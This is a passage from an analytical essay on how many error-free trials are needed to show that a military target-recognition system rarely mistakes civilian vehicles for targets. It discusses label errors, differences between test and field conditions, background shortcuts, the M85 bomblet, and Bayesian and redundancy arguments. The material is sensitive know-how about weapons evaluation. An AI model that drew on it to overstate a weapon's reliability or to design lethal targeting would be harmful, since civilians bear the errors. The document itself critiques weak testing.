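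Public image collections fall far short of that. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers used software to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them. Telling a civilian car from a tank is easier than telling apart some of ImageNet's dog breeds, so military labels may well be more accurate. But even in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the researchers found 15 wrong labels among 10,000 test images, which is 15 times the error rate the commander allows.

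Missing labels cause the same trouble. In one of Patel and Jung's runs on KITTI, 1,536 of the detections scored as wrong were in places where the annotators had marked nothing, or only a car that slightly overlapped the detection. Some of these may be real cars that the annotators missed, but Patel and Jung didn't measure how many.

Wrong labels can also come in groups. If testers label each vehicle once and copy the label to all 100 of its images, and one vehicle label in a thousand is wrong, about three in four tests of 300 vehicles will have no wrong labels. In the rest, a perfect recogniser will appear to make at least 100 errors.

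### Errors that the label hides

Testers usually respond to a surprising error by looking at the image again. In this example, they would examine the 30 disagreements, see 30 army trucks, correct the labels and pass the recogniser. They would be right here, but rechecking only the disagreements is biased as a general method, because it can remove errors from the recogniser's record but never add any.

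Rechecking the images on which the label and the recogniser disagree can't find the errors they share. Suppose the supplier collects images of 30,000 civilian vehicles and 10,000 army trucks. Ten of the civilian vehicles are flatbeds carrying pipes, which look so much like rocket launchers that the analyst labels them as targets. The recogniser makes the same mistake, so there are no disagreements to recheck. The true misidentification rate is ten in 30,000, over three times the limit, but the test counts the ten flatbeds as correct detections. It records no errors on the other 29,990 civilian vehicles, which are just enough for the system to pass.

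The analyst and the recogniser are likely to make the same mistakes whenever they work from the same image, since whatever misleads one may mislead the other. This is even more likely if the recogniser was trained on that analyst's labels. Schachter recommends labelling during data collection rather than months later, and warns that labels are error-prone for vehicles that appear in the images but aren't part of the test. All ordinary civilian traffic falls into this group. He also mentions work on automating the labelling, which would save a lot of labour but could give the labels and the recogniser even more mistakes in common.

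Checking a random sample of the agreements helps, but the sample has to be large. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten flatbeds among roughly 10,000 agreed targets, testers would need to recheck about 2,600 of them. They would also need better evidence than the same picture, such as a record of who owned the vehicle or a note from someone who had stood next to it.

The work of identifying vehicles grows quickly with the size of the test area. Schachter's example is an area the size of Connecticut, where a military truck might be driving to its base or standing outside an armoury as decoration. To test his limit of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, the rule of three would require only about 3,000 square kilometres without a false alarm, around a fifth of the state. But no team could identify every vehicle in even that fifth while the vehicles kept moving.

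Testers may not have to check every label for the commander's purpose. The recogniser can misidentify a civilian vehicle only by calling it a target, so testers will find every misidentification if they check every vehicle it nominates, whether or not the label agrees. There will be few to check on an ordinary road with no army trucks. A recogniser exactly at the commander's limit would nominate about three vehicles in 30,000, and the testers would need only a count of the rest. Label error is therefore easier to deal with than dependence, as long as somebody can reach each nominated vehicle before it drives away. A patrol car could do this on a road at home, but nobody can in enemy territory, where testers must again rely on an analyst's opinion of an image.

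## Differences between test conditions and the field

Suppose the supplier solves both problems. He returns with correctly labelled images of 30,000 different civilian vehicles, and his recogniser labels none of them a target. But he collected the images in his own country, mostly on clear days and never in snow, and the commander will use the recogniser abroad in winter. The rule of three gives a valid bound on the rate at which the recogniser mistakes civilian vehicles for targets on the roads and in the weather shown in his images, but the rate could be far higher where the commander will use it.

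### How a rare condition can use up the limit

A recogniser's error rate varies with the operating conditions, so its rate in the field depends on how often it meets each one:

field rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ.

Here *w* is the share of encounters with civilians that happen in a given condition, and *p* is the misidentification rate in that condition. The rate in a test follows the same formula, with the test's own shares. A test is representative if its shares match those of the intended use, and the two rates are then equal. The figures in this example are invented:

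| Condition | Share of test | Share of field encounters | Errors per 10,000 vehicles | Added to test rate | Added to field rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Clear night | 10% | 49% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0% | 1% | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.28 | 1.59 |

The commander's limit is one error per 10,000 vehicles. The recogniser makes 0.28 errors per 10,000 in the test but 1.59 in the field. Only 1% of field encounters happen in snow, but the recogniser mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles in snow for targets, so snow alone causes one error per 10,000 vehicles, enough to reach the limit. The supplier could test a million more vehicles in clear weather without discovering this.

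### Reweighting a test to match the field

Testers can correct their results if they know how the proportions in the test set differ from those in the field. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers would get that figure if they weighted their results by the real ratio.

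The commander can do the same with day and night. Leave the snow aside, and suppose that half of her encounters will be at night, compared with 3,000 of the supplier's 30,000 images. Each night image then has to count as five, and each day image as five-ninths of one. This makes the result less certain, because a tenth of the images now decides half of it. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective number of trials as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

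30,000² / (3,000 × 5² + 27,000 × (5/9)²) = 10,800.

Kish's formula assumes that error rates are similar by day and by night, which an error-free test can't confirm. In the worst case, every error happens at night. Testing 3,000 night images without an error shows only that the night rate is below about one in 1,000, so the overall rate could be as high as one in 2,000, the same bound she would get from 6,000 representative trials. Weighting can't correct for the missing snow, because the test has no snow images to count more heavily.

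Reweighting also requires knowing the shares in the field. Wiesbrock proposes that experts state how often each feature of the setting occurs and how these features depend on one another, as snow depends on the season. Software then works out how likely each combination is and draws test cases to match. The worked example is a driverless train, whose operator can survey every signal and crossing on the line. Armies seldom know a future battlefield so well. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), a report for the Pentagon, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues argue that statistical sampling will not work for autonomous systems because the right distribution is probably unknown, "even in the absence of an adversary". That is a fair description of a war that has not started, but it seems too pessimistic for a recogniser that will watch one accessible road, where an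 unarmed drone could count the traffic first.

### Testing each condition separately

A commander who doesn't know how often each condition will occur in the field can ask for stronger evidence, namely that the recogniser meets her error limit in every condition. If it does, it will also meet the limit in any mixture of those conditions.

Suppose the testers define 20 conditions and run 29,956 clean trials in each, about 600,000 in all. That is enough if she will reject the recogniser unless it passes all 20 tests, because a condition in which it exceeds the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing its own test. It isn't enough if she plans to use the recogniser wherever it passes. There are then 20 chances of a lucky pass, and the probability of at least one can reach 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds together, testers can allow each a 0.25% risk of being wrong. Each condition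 then takes

ln 0.0025 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 59,912 clean trials,

or about 1.2 million for all 20. The 720 bins in the earlier example would take about 69 million.

Rare conditions can have looser limits on misidentification. If snow never exceeds 1% of encounters, a misidentification rate in snow of one in 1,000 would use only a tenth of the commander's allowance, and testers could demonstrate that rate with 2,995 error-free trials. But she would have to be sure that snow stays rare. The vehicles tested in each condition also have to be representative of those in the field, since 59,912 trials with family cars in snow provide no evidence about snow-covered tractors.

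### Kinds of vehicle missing from the test

Testers who work from a list of vehicles and conditions can't cover any that are missing from it, but they can estimate the share of future encounters that will be of an unseen kind. The Good-Turing estimate of this share is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Alan Turing devised the method as a wartime codebreaker, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

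Suppose testers survey 30,000 civilian vehicles on a road, sort them by body type and load, and find 60 kinds that appear only once. They then collect test images of every kind they found. An estimated 0.2% of future vehicles (60/30,000) will be of kinds the survey missed. This is because a vehicle picked at random from the survey has a 60 in 30,000 chance of being the only one of its kind there, and the next vehicle on the road has nearly the same chance of being a kind not in the survey.

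If the recogniser misidentifies 5% of vehicles of unlisted kinds, those errors alone will use up the commander's whole allowance. She could safely ignore these vehicles in the worst case, where the recogniser misidentifies every one, only if the survey included no more than three kinds seen just once.

The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort vehicles into kinds. If they record every vehicle's colour, load and dents, nearly all will be unique, and if they use only "car" and "truck", none will. The estimate also applies only to roads like the one they surveyed. Testers who show the recogniser a representative sample of the actual traffic don't need the estimate, because the rule of three already allows for kinds the sample missed.

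### Performance in unfamiliar places

A recogniser that works well in one set of conditions can work badly in another. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, reports an example described by Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general. Experimental software worked well when its sensor viewed the scene from a slant and the task was to find one surface-to-surface missile. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

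The 90% in the headline was the software's confidence in its own answers, not its measured accuracy. That confidence stayed high while most of the answers were wrong. The story is an official's anecdote and doesn't include the number of trials. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the story doesn't show which of these changes caused the failure.

Maven had similar trouble over a longer period, with its accuracy falling from about 60% to below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book about Maven, told The Wire China that its early training data came largely from drone footage of the Middle East. When the military used the software in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book,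 gives a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan.

In Ukraine, according to Manson, Maven struggled to recognise objects in snow or to tell intact tanks from ones that had lost their turrets, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores recovered after the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had contractors retrain the software. This work took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

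None of these figures is a misidentification rate, and a low figure may reflect missed tanks rather than danger to civilians. But according to the review, Maven also detected things that weren't there. In 2018 it labelled trees in Afghanistan as people and rocks as buildings, and long after it went into use in Ukraine it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. A good score in one place is therefore weak evidence of a good score in another. These reports don't show whether a change of place makes errors against civilians more or less common.

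### Recognition by background

One reason a good test score may not carry over to the field is that a network can identify many test targets from the background alone. The MSTAR programme released a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, which researchers have used to compare recognisers for more than 25 years. Modern neural networks identify about 99% of the test vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only the vehicle scored 98.5%.

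A system can identify the vehicle from the ground around it because of how the original team collected the images. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain that the scenes are all flat grassland, but that the height, density and wetness of the vegetation affect the radar echo. These backgrounds differed between vehicle types. The standard training and test images show similar scenes, and the radar's downward angle differs by only two degrees between them, so the same background clues help identify the vehicle in both.

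Li and colleagues also measured how much networks rely on the ground. They replaced the vehicle, its radar shadow and the ground with noise in every combination, and averaged how much each region added to the network's score for the right answer. Across eight networks, the ground supplied between 27% and 50% of the total. A buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on the ground. That network had an accuracy of 98.2%, but the vehicle supplied only 27% of its total.

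Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. A network trained on two simple scenes identified 96.8% of the vehicles in other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in images of a factory area, a city and woodland. With the background removed from the images, a network scored 94.7% in the training scenes and 30.8% in the new ones. The background therefore caused some of the loss in accuracy, but most of it had another cause. A larger model, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 other radar images, reached only 16.8% in the new scenes.

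The radar's angle mattered too. In a separate experiment with less training data, accuracy was between 83% and 89% when a network was tested at the angle it had trained on. It averaged 57% when the angle differed by 15 degrees and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees.

Another of Shaya's results may matter more for civilians. At that 45-degree gap, the network identified 22.4% of vehicles when it had no images of any type from the test angle. When it had images from that angle for all but a few types, it identified only 9.0% of the vehicles of those few types, and labelled most of them as types for which it did have such images. A military developer can measure every target type from every angle but will never have complete data on civilian traffic. If the same effect occurs in a military recogniser, it will tend to label unfamiliar civilian vehicles as targets. Shaya tested civilian types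 only against one another, so nobody has yet shown this effect for weapons.

A test with no errors could hide such a fault. Suppose the supplier photographed army trucks on a grassy range and civilian vehicles on roads, and the recogniser learned that vehicles on grass are targets. It would make no errors on 30,000 civilian vehicles on roads, but would mistake a tractor in a field for a target. Shaya recommends publishing scores for the background alone and the vehicle alone beside every accuracy figure. The commander could ask for both scores and have the supplier photograph some tractors on the range.

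### The M85 bomblet

The M85 artillery bomblet has no target-recognition system, but its failure rates in tests and in war are unusually well documented. It has a self-destruct mechanism that is supposed to explode it if the main fuze fails, and makers and armies said that fewer than 1% would be left as duds. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares Norwegian tests with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon after Israel used the weapon there in 2006.

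The Norwegian army fired 9,408 bomblets and counted 104 duds, or 1.11%. The rate was 0.92% with a smaller propellant charge and 1.47% with a larger one. The 95% upper bound on the overall dud rate under test conditions was about 1.3%. At three sites in Lebanon, King and colleagues found dud rates of at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%, all at least seven times that bound. The army could have fired another 100,000 bomblets onto the same range without predicting these rates.

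The Lebanese figures are less certain than the Norwegian one. Clearance teams recorded only sites with unexploded bomblets, so the sample excludes strikes that left none. This raises the measured dud rate, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Each shell held 49 bomblets. At the test's dud rate, 58% of single-shell strikes would have left no duds, and the other 42% would have had an average dud rate of 2.6%. King and colleagues also left out duds from shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered their figures. However, another clearance group's quick check of a different site suggested 1.5% to 3%, and only three sites had enough evidence for firm figures, so the study doesn't establish an average for the war.

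The reasons for the gap are partly unclear. The Norwegian range was flat, hard gravel, which helps the main fuze work, but the ground in Lebanon was also mostly hard. The bomblets in Lebanon were six or seven years older. King and colleagues found that a larger charge spins the shell faster and damages more bomblets, and some guns, including Israel's, can use a larger charge than any used in the test.

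The self-destruct mechanism, which was meant to prevent duds, was also tested far less than the size of the trial suggested. The main fuze worked so well on gravel that the mechanism was needed only 35 times, and it failed nine of those times. Similarly, a test of 30,000 civilian vehicles might include only 35 tractors.

Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns against cluster munitions, published the study and reissued it in 2025. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says that no newer bomblet changes the main conclusions. The tenfold gap doesn't apply to recognisers, which fail in different ways. If the commander wanted a tenfold margin anyway, the supplier would have to show a rate of one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 trials without an error. Even then, the margin might still be too small.

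### Enemies who adapt

An enemy may change conditions in the field to defeat a recogniser. Suppose the recogniser misidentifies 5% of the civilian vehicles it sees through smoke, and smoke affects 0.1% of encounters. Smoke then adds 0.5 errors per 10,000 vehicles, which is half the commander's limit of 1. If the enemy starts burning tyres and oil beside the road to hide its trucks, and smoke then affects 10% of encounters, it adds 50 errors per 10,000 vehicles, or 50 times the limit. This happens even though the software hasn't changed and the original test correctly measured how it would perform in the old conditions.

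The enemy in this example wants to hide its trucks. It may not care what happens to civilians in the smoke, or it may see propaganda value in their deaths. In either case, the average error rate across past encounters is a poor predictor of the rate in future ones, because an opponent who can choose the conditions can push the error rate in the field towards its level in the worst of them.

Testing each condition separately would help. If the recogniser met the limit in smoke, more frequent smoke in the field would not take it over the limit. But the enemy could then switch to a disguise that the testers had not included, and even a large random sample of past traffic cannot include a tactic that nobody has used yet.

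### Confining use to tested conditions

A commander could reasonably limit the recogniser, like any other weapon, to conditions in which testers have shown that it works, such as clear days on main roads. But a person or an automated system has to notice when conditions no longer fall within those limits, and will sometimes fail to.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include such failures in the calculation. Since nobody can test a system representatively in every condition for which it wasn't designed, they assume that it always fails there. If *s* is the share of uses outside the tested range, and *p* is the error rate inside it, then

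field rate ≤ *p*(1 − *s*) + *s*.

In their example, software that reads stop signs in Germany may miss at most 0.2% of them. They estimate that 0.05% of uses will fall outside the tested range, for instance because a driver has crossed into France, so the software may miss at most about 0.15% of signs in testing.

The commander's lower limit allows far fewer unnoticed encounters outside the tested range. If one encounter in 20,000 falls outside it unnoticed, she needs an error rate of at most one in 20,000 inside it, which takes about 59,900 trials without an error to show. If one encounter in 10,000 falls outside it unnoticed, no test result can show that the system meets her limit.

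Assuming that the recogniser always fails outside the range is harsh, since it would hardly label every car in an unfamiliar town a target. Suppose instead that 10% of encounters fall outside the tested range, that a detector misses 2% of these, and that the recogniser misidentifies 5% of the civilians in the encounters it misses. The contribution is

10% × 2% × 5% = one in ten thousand,

which again is the whole allowance. Cutting the detector's miss rate to 1% would leave half the allowance for ordinary errors. Showing a miss rate of 1% takes only 299 clean trials, but those trials need a representative sample of conditions outside the range, and the reason for having a detector was that nobody could list those conditions. A stricter detector will miss fewer, but it will also switch the weapon off more often when nothing is wrong.

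The recogniser's own confidence is a poor way to detect unfamiliar conditions. The Air Force software reported 90% confidence when it was right only about a quarter of the time, so a rule that switched it off when confidence fell below 80% would probably have left it running. A separate detector might still miss the cases that matter most, such as a civilian vehicle that looks so much like a target that neither program flags it as unusual.

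A weapon can measure time reliably and can usually find its position by satellite, though an enemy may jam the signal. Detecting that local farmers have bought a new model of tractor is much harder. Restrictions are therefore most convincing when the approved conditions are defined by place and time, and when few civilians are there.

In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes an argument she has heard for accepting weaker recognition in a Pacific war. The military would declare part of the ocean a war zone and give merchant ships and small boats time to leave. It could then treat whatever remained as hostile, even if the software detected only that something was there. Ramos, who led US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but accepts in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that they may work on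 the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them.

The argument is sound about the number of errors, because a recogniser will misidentify few civilians if few are present. But declaring a zone doesn't make the software better at recognising them. Suppose 500 fishing boats normally work in the zone and 99% of them leave. Software that detects only "a vessel" will label all five remaining boats as targets, a misidentification rate of 100%. The crews' safety then depends on whether the warning reached them and whether they could leave, which a recogniser test doesn't cover. There are also technical problems at sea. Manson told The Wire China that a drop of spray can disrupt tracking on a drone boat with only one camera, and said on the podcast that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the Pentagon's drones.

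A weapon that attacks only transmitting air-defence radars has an easier task than one that looks for trucks, because few civilian objects send out similar signals. Testers could list most of those that do, such as airport and weather radars, and measure each one. But an enemy could still put a decoy transmitter on the roof of a block of flats.

An enemy that learns of the restrictions can also plan its movements around them. If the commander may use the recogniser only on clear days, enemy trucks will travel at night and in snow, and her own side will press her to use it in those conditions too.

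## What prior evidence and redundant recognisers can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, but the commander usually knows something about the recogniser before the test. Her supplier may have built good recognisers in the past, or may have put two recognisers in the weapon so that it attacks only when both agree. Either fact could reduce the number of trials she needs, but only if she has evidence for the weight she gives it.

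### Starting from some confidence

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which is how probable she thinks each possible error rate is before the test. After the test, she gives more weight to the rates that make the results more likely. Unlike the 95% in the rule of three, the figure she ends with is the probability that this particular recogniser meets the limit.

Suppose the commander thinks the misidentification rate is either one in 100,000 or just above one in 10,000, and that the lower rate is nine times as likely. She tests the recogniser on 8,300 civilian vehicles and sees no errors. A recogniser with the lower rate has a 92% chance of that result and one with the higher rate has a 44% chance, a ratio of 2.1. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies her prior odds of 9 to 1 by that ratio and gets 19 to 1. She is now 95% confident of the lower rate, after little more than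 a quarter of the trials that the rule of three requires.

She had most of that confidence before the test. She would also have to explain why she considered only two rates, when the true rate could be anything from zero to one.

### How a convenient prior can decide the result

Statisticians often spread the prior over all possible rates with a standard curve. The choice of curve hardly matters when a test produces many errors. After 20 errors in 50,000 trials, a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives an average rate of 4.2 in ten thousand. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near zero, gives 4.1. The choice matters more after no errors in 5,000 trials, when the flat prior gives 2.0 in ten thousand, twice the 1.0 from the Jeffreys prior.

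The answer to the commander's question depends even more on the choice of prior. The table shows the results under three priors, given that the system made no errors on her 5,000 images. The third prior treats every tenfold range of error rates between one in a billion and one as equally likely.

| Prior | Confidence in the limit before the test | Confidence after 5,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|
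| Flat | 0.01% | 39% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 68% |
| Equal weight for each tenfold range | 56% | 95% |

None of these priors is based on knowledge of this recogniser, yet a supplier who picked the third could claim 95% confidence from a test six times too small. Starting that prior's range at one in a million instead of one in a billion would reduce the confidence to 88%.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to shorten road tests of driver-assistance systems and concluded that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less testing. The Jeffreys prior lowers the required distance only because it favours low rates from the start. They recommend the flat prior until there is a standard way of turning earlier evidence into a prior. For the commander, the Jeffreys prior would cut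 the test from about 30,000 clean trials to 19,200, while the flat prior would save only one trial.

### Assuming the least favourable prior

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only the beliefs she can defend, rather than a full prior distribution. In the paper's main example, these are a probability *θ* that the error rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *ε*, and a lower bound on that rate, since tyres and engines fail even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that leaves her least confident after the test.

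Their theorem identifies that prior. If the test had no errors, it contains only two rates. It puts probability *θ* on the goal itself, because among the recognisers that meet the goal, those are the least likely to pass a clean test. It puts the rest just above the required limit *p*, because those are the unacceptable recognisers most likely to pass. It puts nothing in between, since recognisers there would meet the limit and raise her confidence. After *n* clean trials, her guaranteed confidence is

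*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

This is the commander's two-rate calculation. Her 95% therefore holds for every prior that gives a 90% chance that the rate is one in 100,000 or lower, and she no longer has to justify considering only two rates.

To reach 95% confidence, she needs about ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*) clean trials:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
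|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

A tester who starts with 50% confidence in the claim being tested needs more trials than under the rule of three, because the method uses the worst case for the other 50%. She saves trials only if she starts above about 56%. At 95%, she needs no test because she already has the confidence it was meant to provide.

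The goal also has to be well below the limit. If she were 90% confident of a rate of at most one in 20,000, rather than one in 100,000, she would need 14,900 clean trials. With a goal of one in 12,500, she would need 37,400. No number of clean trials can give her guaranteed confidence in a rate below the goal, because her stated beliefs give her no reason to expect one.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's calculation for automated cars. An assessor might start out 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. She would then need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is no worse than human drivers, whereas RAND's calculation requires 275 million. If she started only 10% confident, she would need 476 million. Zhao and colleagues stress that 95% confidence has a different meaning in the two methods, so the 69 million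 miles would not establish the same conclusion as RAND's 275 million.

The advantage disappears when errors occur. Suppose a fleet has caused 43 deaths and its maker claims a rate of at most 8.72 deaths per billion miles, 20% below the human rate. Under a flat prior, which gives practically the same answer as RAND's method when there are no deaths, the fleet must drive 6.4 billion miles to support that claim with 95% confidence. Under the conservative method, with the same 90% starting belief as before, it must drive 79 billion miles.

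A single misidentification would have a similar effect on the commander's test. If she sets the floor at one in a billion, she needs about 122,600 trials instead of 8,300. Under the ordinary bound, she would need only 47,400 after one error. The least favourable prior is now one in which a recogniser that meets the goal almost never errs, so one error is strong evidence that this recogniser doesn't meet it. With a floor of one in a million, 54,100 trials are enough, and with no floor, no number of trials is enough. Even if her initial belief seemed harmless, the number of trials she needs after one error could depend on the floor she chose for the best possible recogniser.

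The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the most pessimistic prior for estimating the average error rate can be too optimistic for estimating the chance of meeting a limit, so an assessor can't reuse one pessimistic prior for every question. She can make the result less pessimistic by adding beliefs she can defend. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as those beliefs approach a full prior.

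### What could justify 90% confidence

The saving of more than 21,000 trials depends on the 90% confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest getting such confidence from a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and can, for example, stop the car. Engineers can check such software by conventional methods. A weapon could have a similar subsystem that blocks fire outside an approved area or at objects of the wrong length. Checking it would show that it enforces those rules, but the weapon would still rely on the learned recogniser to avoid firing at a civilian truck of the right length inside the area.

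A developer's record is another possible source of prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues would use the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as hoped. Suppose the supplier has built eight similar recognisers and all eight had error rates below one in 100,000. If the commander began with no opinion about the supplier's success rate, a standard formula gives her 90% confidence that the ninth will also be that good. But showing this for each of the first eight takes about 300,000 error-free trials, or 2.4 million in all. An army might already have such records from years of use, but collecting them just to shorten one test would take far more trials than it saved.

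Similarity is also hard to judge because, as Betschinske and colleagues warn, even small changes to software can greatly alter its behaviour. Robustness checks, independent reviews and the developer's methods are also evidence, and Salako and Muhammad point to formal procedures, already used in nuclear risk studies, for turning expert judgement on such evidence into a probability. These procedures let others inspect the judgement but don't ensure that it is correct, and Salako and Muhammad advise repeating the calculation with every defensible value. If the commander's experts can't agree whether the probability is 75% or 90%, she needs 20,500 trials rather than 8,300.

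For a learned recogniser, 90% confidence before testing is hard to defend today. Zhao and colleagues say that ways to support sufficiently strong prior beliefs still need to be investigated. The formula is still useful for checking claims. If a supplier says that 5,000 clean images made him 95% confident, then under the same assumptions he must have been 92.4% confident before the test. The commander can ask what the 92.4% was based on, and reject any answer that relies on the same 5,000 images.

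### Records that mix two kinds of error

Some records list errors without specifying whether they were misidentifications or missed targets. Salako and Muhammad show that, without this detail, even a conservative method can make an assessor too optimistic.

One example is a monitor that decides when to intervene in an automated car, and can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor's total error rate is at most 1.09 in ten billion decisions. As long as the monitor makes no errors, it makes no difference whether the record distinguishes the two kinds of error. After about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor makes one error, and the assessor's confidence drops below the 95% she requires.

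| What the record shows and what she assumes | Further correct decisions needed to restore 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| An error of unknown kind | About 10 billion |
| The kind of error, with a floor under the rate of each kind | About 10 trillion |
| The kind of error, with a floor only under the total rate | No number is enough |

In the last row, her beliefs set a minimum only for the total error rate, so a good monitor might never raise a false alarm and make all its rare errors by missing dangers. Under the least favourable prior, every good monitor is like that, so one false alarm rules them all out and her confidence falls to zero. If the record doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers, the calculation can't rule those monitors out, and it gives a higher confidence only because it uses less information.

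Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible split and using the lowest result. If there are two errors of unknown kind, the possible splits are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. The commander can more simply require a separate count of misidentifications when she orders the test, since her limit covers only those.

### Two recognisers instead of one

A supplier can also try to avoid a large test by fitting the weapon with two recognisers and having it attack only what both label a target. The weapon then misidentifies a civilian vehicle only when both recognisers do. If each misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 100 and their errors are independent, both misidentify the same vehicle once in 100 × 100, or 10,000.

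Showing that a recogniser's error rate is at most one in 100 takes 299 trials without an error, or 368 if testers split the 5% risk between the two recognisers. Testers can show the same 368 vehicles to both, so the test is about one-eightieth the size of the original. But the weapon would find fewer real targets. If each recogniser detects 90% of army trucks and their misses are also independent, both will detect only 81% of the trucks.

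All of this relies on independence. If each recogniser has a misidentification rate of *p*, and the correlation between their errors on the same vehicle is *r*, the joint rate is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at one in 100 and *r* at 0.1, the probability that both recognisers err on the same vehicle is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about one in 900. When the first recogniser errs, the second also errs 11% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

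| Correlation between errors | Joint rate if each errs once in 100 | Rate each needs for a joint rate of 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials to show that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 160 | 480 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 would cut the test by more than two-thirds. But the supplier would have to prove that the correlation was no higher, which takes about as many trials as he hoped to save. To show that the second recogniser errs on at most one in 100 of the civilian vehicles that the first mistakes for targets, he needs 299 vehicles that the first mistakes for targets and the second does not. If the first makes this mistake once in 100 vehicles, he must test about 29,900 civilian vehicles to find them. *Does Redundancy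 in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reaches the same conclusion by a different method, with a formula that gives about 27,000 trials for the commander's limit.

### Why recognisers make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that they did not. According to the theory that accompanied such experiments, which *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts, some inputs are hard for everyone, so versions fail together no matter how separately the teams worked.

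Suppose flatbeds carrying pipes make up 2% of traffic, and each of two recognisers mistakes half of them for rocket launchers but never misidentifies anything else. Each recogniser therefore misidentifies one vehicle in 100. Even if they err independently on any given flatbed, they will make the same mistake on a quarter of the flatbeds, or one vehicle in 200. That is 50 times the commander's limit, although the two programs have no flaw in common.

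Shared training images make the problem worse, because recognisers from two suppliers may learn the same mistakes from the labels.

A crew that reviews nominations also acts as a second recogniser. In the invented district where software nominated ten civilian vehicles, the crew wrongly approved two. If the crew would misidentify one in 100 civilian vehicles picked at random, and its errors were independent of the software's, it would wrongly approve an average of 0.1 of those ten vehicles. But the only civilian vehicles the crew sees are those that have already fooled the software, and these are likely to be harder than average to identify.

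### Measured correlations

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often pairs of small neural networks erred together on handwritten letters and on photographs of ten kinds of object. When the two networks had the same design and training images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Using different designs barely changed these correlations. Training each network on separate images lowered them more, but only to 0.58 and 0.65.

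They then penalised networks during training for making the same mistakes as one another. This reduced the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. The most promising result came from showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, which gave an average correlation of about 0.25. They concluded that redundancy could reduce the required data at most tenfold.

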